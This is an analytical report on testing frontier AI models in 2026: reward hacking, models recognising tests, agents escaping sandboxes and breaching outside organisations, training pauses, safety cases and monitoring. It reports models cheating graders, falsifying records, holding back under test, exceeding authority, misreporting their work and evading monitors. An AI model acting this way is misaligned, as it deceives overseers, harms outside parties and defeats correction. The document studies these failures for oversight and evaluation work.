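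### Ways to keep measuring

One proposal is to test models on open research problems, which have no known answer that a model could have memorized. GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics before its release, so such problems can reveal abilities that a saturated test can't measure. But they are awkward to use as tests because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, and a model's failure means little if the problem has no solution. Once a model solves a problem, testers can't use it to measure the next model. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is searching real software for unknown flaws, as Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra. In biology, the equivalent is asking a model to invent a new pathogen and then checking whether it works, which would be indefensible.

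Testers can also build tests that they can make harder. AISI plans to correct the fault in Zero Energy so that models no longer start with inside access, according to a statement Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. It also plans to isolate parts of the network better and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It could then add an automated defender, shorten the time available or reduce the budget, and record the setting at which each model begins to fail. Adjusting these settings is much cheaper than building a new network each time. It works as long as the harder settings make the test more like a real attack, since a model that fails because it runs out of tokens may be just as dangerous to a company.

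Budgets are easier to set when testers avoid unnecessary attempts. AISI has released a tool that repeats a test only while the result is uncertain. If a model has solved a task 20 times in a row, testers can skip another 20 attempts and use the compute on a task it solves half the time.

The third option is to pool weak results. After their trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is much narrower than the original, although they added no participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the researchers think an effect above that range is unlikely.

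Pooling achieves this precision by assuming that the tasks are related, so that success at growing cells is some evidence of success at producing a virus. That assumption is reasonable within one laboratory procedure but riskier across a whole set of safety tests, where a single unusual skill may matter more than the average. In the trial, AI helped people grow cells but not assemble DNA. If a new model could also help with DNA assembly, a pooled estimate would be slow to reflect the change.

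## Why a model's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour in use

A harder test helps only if a model behaves in it much as it would in real use. Its behaviour may differ because the test doesn't resemble real use, because the model exploits the scorer instead of doing the task, or because the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difference between performance in pre-release tests and performance in practice the "evaluation gap".

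| Problem | Effect on measured capability | Effect on alignment results |
|---|---|---|
| The test differs from real use | Too high if the test leaves out real difficulties, too low if real users have better tools or more compute | Too good or too bad |
| The model exploits the scorer | Too high if nobody notices, possibly too low if testers count every exploit as a failure | Too good if the grader is fooled; otherwise the exploit is evidence of misbehaviour |
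| The model recognises the test | Too low if the model holds back | Too good or too bad, depending on what the model thinks the test measures |

In AISI's hacking tests, the lack of defenders in Zero Energy made models look stronger than they would be in real use, and the token limit on the shorter tasks made them look weaker.

Hidden ability is harder to establish, because a model that holds back gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. When outside testers examined GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and did worse as a result, deliberately or not. That is possible, but the testers used different tasks, which could also explain the disagreement. Further training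 on similar tasks would help separate the two explanations.

### When a model exploits the scorer

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. NIST, the American government's standards institute, links it to reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed task can reward a model for using a loophole. The model may then look for loopholes in tests too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the weaknesses behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and argued that benchmark designers should protect against cheating from the start.

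Finding the cheating takes a lot of work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its staff checked OpenAI's o3. On one set of research tasks, they read the attempts with unusually high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every attempt at those tasks and found many more cases. Many of these attempts to cheat had failed, so their scores had not stood out. For other tasks, which were scored only as pass or fail, METR had another model look for suspicious attempts. Both methods also flagged many honest attempts.

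Testers then have to decide how to count the cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a group of long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers exclude those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are longer than the model's 50% time horizon by the first count, but shorter by the other two.

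METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored. It was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours when cheating attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. If horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest values are about a year and a half of progress apart.

When a model cheats on a test task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and none of these is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving it out is misleading if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, because the remaining tasks are easier. Counting it as a success gives a customer little information about whether the model can do the work. A security team might still want to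 study the successful cheats, because breaking into a scorer can take hacking skill.

Since December 2026, outsiders have been able to compare how often different companies' AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by using the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The tracker reports each rate as an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

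Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The gap between 4% and 60% is too large to result from Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% might result from it, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

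Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also does private testing for AI developers (Gray Swan, 2026). It keeps the scenarios secret, but a model can still recognise that a scenario is a test. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest of these rates, shows more signs of such recognition than GPT-6 Astra.

### Four ways to look for evaluation awareness

The most common way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions one. This misses recognition that the model does not write down. OpenAI faced this problem with o3 in a scenario that tempts a model to falsify records. Near the end of its training for capabilities, o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, the figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training,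 evaluation, and oversight*, that it could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words.

Researchers can also show a model transcripts of tests and of real conversations and ask it which are which. They often report the result as AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices during a task.

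Measurements of whether a model is aware of being tested also depend on the choice of transcripts and question. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) found that 11.25% of the variation in their measurements came from which model had written the real-use transcripts. Changing that model could change which tested model seemed most aware. A question that worked very well for one model could do little better than chance with another.

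A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, can reveal that it recognises a test even when its text never mentions this. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues found that a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, separated test prompts from real ones. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a pattern may come from familiarity with a particular benchmark. A model that remembers the questions could produce it without being able to recognise a new test.

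The most direct way to check whether a test predicts behaviour in use is to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar real work. This can show that the test is misleading even if nobody knows why. But no two situations match exactly, and a serious failure may be so rare in real work that there are no cases to compare.

### What successive models have shown

eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* reports an early case from March 2025. Apollo Research had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test along with evidence that a high score would prevent its deployment. In one run, the model prepared several wrong answers, then reasoned that this seemed to be a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. Models without a reasoning stage mentioned evaluation in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also had less opportunity to do so.

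That September, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives later figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One version of Apollo's biology test | 33% |
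| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's alignment tests | about 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Six Apollo environments | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same six environments | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same replayed tasks | 9.6% |

Only the rows that share a setting are comparable. In both such pairs, the newer model showed more awareness. When Apollo let GPT-6 Astra reason for as long as possible, the rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

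In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The drop could reflect a large improvement in honesty, but it could also reflect Astra recognising the test more often. Apollo could not compare how often the two models recognised the test, because it could not read Sol's reasoning.

OpenAI reported even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic reported more in Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in its other recent models. Thezvi expects future Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. The trend supports his concern, but a rise across two or three models is weak evidence that future models will detect every evaluation.

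### Larger models or more reinforcement learning?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that size has a much weaker effect on a model's ability to tell tests from real use than earlier work on open models had claimed. The earlier work had described this ability as growing with size according to a power law. In the 2026 paper, models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues had measured for people. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. At that rate, a model would need about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B to match the human result.

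Training a model to follow instructions made more difference, raising its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 without making it any larger. Switching on a reasoning mode brought no reliable gain, which suggests that the low rates Apollo found in models without reasoning may partly reflect what the models wrote down rather than what they could recognise.

The evidence from o3 points more specifically to reinforcement learning. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment-test runs in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training included no alignment tests, and OpenAI had not yet begun safety training. The model's size did not change, so it cannot explain the rise.

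OpenAI uses "metagaming" for the broader behaviour of reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that are not part of the task as described. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. In the record-falsifying scenario, it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer. A likely reason is that every task in reinforcement learning has a grader, so a model can score better by working out what the grader rewards.

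This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase awareness, but not that it explains most of the increase from one frontier model to the next. New models also tend to have more compute, different training text and better general reasoning. Developers could measure each training stage's contribution by running the same awareness tests on checkpoints before and after it, as OpenAI did with o3.

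### Awareness does not always improve behaviour

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini not to lie, withhold information or secretly break rules. These covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers then edited the models' reasoning to see how awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Removing remarks about a test made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement may have depended on the models thinking they were in a test.

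By contrast, in a scenario where o3 learned that a high score would count against its deployment, the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between its capability training and its release. Misbehaviour rose too, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and at similar moments in real programming work. The test begins when a model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and records whether it tries to get around the barrier. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

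The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their behaviour seemed to depend most on what they thought the test measured. When a model guessed correctly that it should respect the warning, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it did so only 22.8% of the time, and it may have ignored the genuine warning because it mistook it for an attacker's trick.

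OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, adds that models with better scores on this test still tended to behave better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both. It would be a poor basis for a rule that allows release only below a fixed rate. The study covered only six models and matched the situations only approximately, so other tests may not rank models as well.

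GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to interpret a model's suspicion that it is being tested. AISI placed the model in simulations of difficult hacking tests, where it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were, the runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then exceeded their authority, so a model's belief that it is in a test can make it more dangerous in real use.

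A similar dispute concerns the test based on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI planted an easier but forbidden route beside each hacking problem, and GPT-6 Astra never tried it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up is contrived and the model reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning was largely about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, not about the planted route. It also says it did not build training tasks to match the test, though it penalised cheating elsewhere. The critic has good reason to distrust this result, but the model's reasoning does not establish that it recognised the trap.

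### Ways to make tests more realistic

OpenAI's December post describes making tests realistic as work that has to be repeated, because test environments that fool one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Stronger models notice invented data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that seem too convenient. Test designers can remove some of these clues, but not all. For example, AISI could not let GPT-6 Astra attack real software projects, so it used other models to simulate the outside world, and Astra sometimes noticed their mistakes.

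Replaying real work removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given to AI, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue from there. Software reconstructed the files and simulated the tools' replies. A monitor found serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

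To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed another copy of Sol pairs of continuations, one original and one from Astra's replays. Sol mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice clues that Sol misses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Other models produced many of those records, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

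OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned an evaluation. On those tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. If openly stated awareness had caused the improvement, the gap should have shrunk. Awareness that Astra didn't state could still explain some of the improvement, and the monitor relied on written reasoning, which OpenAI finds less revealing in Astra than in earlier models.

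Replay also cannot reveal a problem that builds up over a long project, because it regenerates only the final step. OpenAI's programmers do not use AI as most customers do, so replaying their work may not show how a model will behave for customers. Serious misbehaviour occurs in about one Astra task in 1,600, so a developer needs a huge number of tasks to compare two models. OpenAI therefore also monitors live work and uses AI agents to search for rare failures.

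Researchers can instead alter a model's internal activations to make it less likely to recognise a test. Anthropic identified activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with fake or suspicious content and with AI safety research. These patterns had grown stronger during training and appeared when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement over those models.

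This experiment comes closest to showing how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and it does not depend on what the model writes about its suspicions. But suppressing a pattern may change more than the model's recognition of tests. A model needs to notice what is suspicious to handle a fraudulent email, for example, so weakening that ability could cause misbehaviour that would not occur in ordinary use. Researchers may also miss some of the patterns involved in that recognition. Most outside testers lack the access needed to check a developer's results.

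## Testing during training, and pauses when the results are bad

Testing a model's safety just before release is early enough only if the model can do little harm before then. In 2026, OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions outside the company while OpenAI was still training or testing them. The company halted training twice and withheld a finished model. Its leaders now want all frontier developers to agree on when to stop, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

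### Harm before release

During reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises using tools, for example by running programs. Developers also test unfinished models on hacking problems and let employees use the models for ordinary work. If the barriers around a model fail during any of these activities, the model can affect people outside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model posted them there publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six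 later record entries cite it.

OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, while this one kept trying. OpenAI withdrew employees' access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replay is good evidence that the same failures are unlikely to recur, but OpenAI concludes that it cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests.

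The Hugging Face breach did more damage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails, were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. The models reached the internet and broke into a Hugging Face database that held, among other things, the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not establish that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

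OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations by then, so the model had been through pre-release testing. But those organisations had a version with safeguards, and the hacking test used one without them, so a good result for the customer version would not have shown that the hacking test was safe to run.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the breach was like a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers. Transformer also warns that models now write much of the code researchers use to build the next model, so a badly aligned one could hide inconvenient results or steer the research in the wrong direction. This would not hurt anyone outside the company at first, and testing the finished successor might not reveal it.

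The AI Security Institute made the same point about timing in October. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development.

### Two pauses in training and a withheld model

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | Evidence behind it | What stopped | For how long | What OpenAI did before continuing |
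|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face breach and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical hacking ability | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, expanded monitoring |
| Hold on the largest run | The same | OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and tests of its safeguards |
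| September halt | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repaired flaws, cut off live internet access, improved monitoring and shutdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results on honesty and on staying within its authority | Release of that model | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | Trained and tested a different version |

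The August pause had no fixed end date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, because a pause in training can also delay research that would make training safer.

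Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

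A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first noticed something. That may not be fast enough, because the model in the contest took an hour to escape its sandbox. OpenAI later built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. Most of the delay now comes from deciding whether to give the order. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

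Despite these precautions, a research model in training reached the internet on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. After the July breach, OpenAI had reduced the connections that could allow this but kept some for services such as logging. During the September halt, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own systems, and they found flaws in almost all of these remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August conditions for restarting had evidently been too weak, although the September incident was much less serious than the July breach.

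OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard because it allows for routes that are hard to exploit, which the next model may find easier. Cutting off live internet access was a more robust step, and the models can still practise searching saved copies of web pages.

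The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had announced finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then, a wider review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

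OpenAI also pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal business one, since users would not have liked the model. Because OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to pull the model, the case is weaker evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

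OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra still left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, although a lack of honest reporting was one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not published a limit, so outsiders cannot tell how much better GPT-6.2 Astra had to be.

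### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. According to the Anadolu news agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

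OpenAI's August pause covered all RL training of its latest models intended for release, while Anthropic's covered only the training tasks it considered riskier. A narrow pause interrupts less training and can last longer. But it works only if the company correctly identifies the dangerous tasks, and a model may misbehave during a task that looks harmless, as OpenAI's long-running model did while trying to improve the training of a small language model.

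Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, the company said it decided this independently of any security incidents. The delay gives safety staff time to prepare before a more capable base model exists. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped in September because something had already gone wrong. But a company that delays only pre-training can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

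After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic had the strongest public models, so thezvi proposed that it pause new Opus and Mythos releases until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

### What OpenAI wants to know before a training run

After a test, someone still has to explain why the result means the next step is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long done this with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for developing AI models as well as deploying them.

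On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that its staff would write before starting or continuing a frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training. Each safety case must address three layers of protection.

The developer must reduce the chance that training teaches the model to misbehave. AI agents and people check the training tasks for faults that would reward cheating, and engineers adjust the graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Staff also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they will block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns or loses reward for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

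The next layer is containment. Engineers secure the sandbox and the computers that run it, then use checkpoints from frontier training runs to look for gaps in both. They keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions so that investigators have a reliable account after an incident.

Finally, monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour during the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

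Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will try to leave its sandbox, a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses a successful escape. The chance of an undetected escape is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitor misses half of successful escapes, the chance rises to one in 200. In a safety case, developers therefore have to justify both the individual figures and the assumption that one safeguard will work when another fails.

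OpenAI's guidelines include a way to challenge such assumptions. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

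OpenAI would open the case to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a software flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers would retrain or rerun the model under altered conditions to find out what caused the misbehaviour, and OpenAI would publish the findings.

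Neither Bu nor The Indian Express reports a figure for the acceptable risk, the share of misbehaviour that monitors must catch, or the level of test recognition that blocks a run. These numbers would matter a great deal. Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in one task in 1,600, roughly the rate OpenAI found when it replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. In 160,000 tasks there would be 100 serious cases. A monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would miss one case and raise about 1,600 false alarms. If each alarm, true or false, takes half an hour to check, staff would need about 850 hours. A less sensitive monitor could halve the work, but staff would need to know how many more serious cases it would miss.

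OpenAI concedes that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. An aircraft usually has the same abilities at the end of a test as at the beginning, but training is meant to change a model's abilities, so a safety case written at the start of a training run may be wrong by the end. thezvi is not sure that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

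### From training to employees and customers

The September guidelines did not cover deployment. On 18 November, OpenAI partly addressed this by explaining its safety reviews before internal use and before release.

The reviewers must decide whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it knows less about the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for their own work, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. Much of that work would be impossible in a sandbox with no outside connections, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding software. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

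A model may therefore be safe enough to train but not safe enough for employees to use. If it tries to reach the internet once in 1,000 tasks, a good sandbox can make those attempts harmless. With live internet access, the same rate could mean several incidents a day.

Who decides at these later stages is less clear than before a training run. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice. OpenAI has not published a numerical standard for "sufficient" protection, so an outsider could not show that a review had reached the wrong answer.

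### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers cannot inspect sandboxes, monitors or training records. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine these systems and talk to the people who run them. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators continually. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'.

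METR had tried this at Anthropic in March. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that the investigators could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

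*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious concerns to the board or another oversight body. It also recommends that evaluators get any information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will test four claims:

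- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims concern training and internal use, which outside testers have rarely been able to examine. Apollo will also list in its two reports the questions it could not assess. But four months is longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's last two flagship releases, so OpenAI may release a new model before Apollo has finished with the current ones. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

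thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller arrangement. The objection is sound, since OpenAI grants access according to what it thinks each assessment needs, and an employee can often follow up an unexpected finding without a new agreement.

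METR spent eleven weeks studying research speed at Anthropic, drawing on internal records and staff interviews. The study is only partial evidence of progress towards continuous safety evaluation, because it began a month before Amodei's pledge and was not a safety assessment.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

Even a company with good internal checks may hesitate to stop if its competitors continue. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki therefore proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common measures of progress and on how monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, Anews reports. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the proposal eight days later. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and would relax them as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system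 if they could not understand it.

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity has an advantage over most safety tests as a basis for limiting training, because developers can forecast it fairly accurately from small runs. They could know before building a model that it would cross the limit.

But perplexity doesn't capture the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose developers agree to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.75. A company with a base model at 0.76 could train it with RL for a year and never reach the limit, even though the model might become much better at hacking. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but doesn't name them in its proposal.

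Altman and Brockman want the main condition for the first threshold to be monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They chose it because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The condition makes sense, since many of OpenAI's other protections depend on detecting a problem in time. A developer might measure monitorability by having a model misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor detected 95 of 100 cases, the developer would still have to decide whether 95% was enough, and a capable model might misbehave in ways that nobody had thought to test.

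A model's written reasoning could also become less useful as evidence during training, as may have happened when o3 largely stopped mentioning oversight. A model could therefore meet a monitorability standard at one checkpoint and fail it at the next, even if its perplexity had not changed.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for a company that broke the rules. A standards body might take on some of this work. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would still need a way to verify perplexity figures that companies calculate on private text, and some power over a member that refused to stop.

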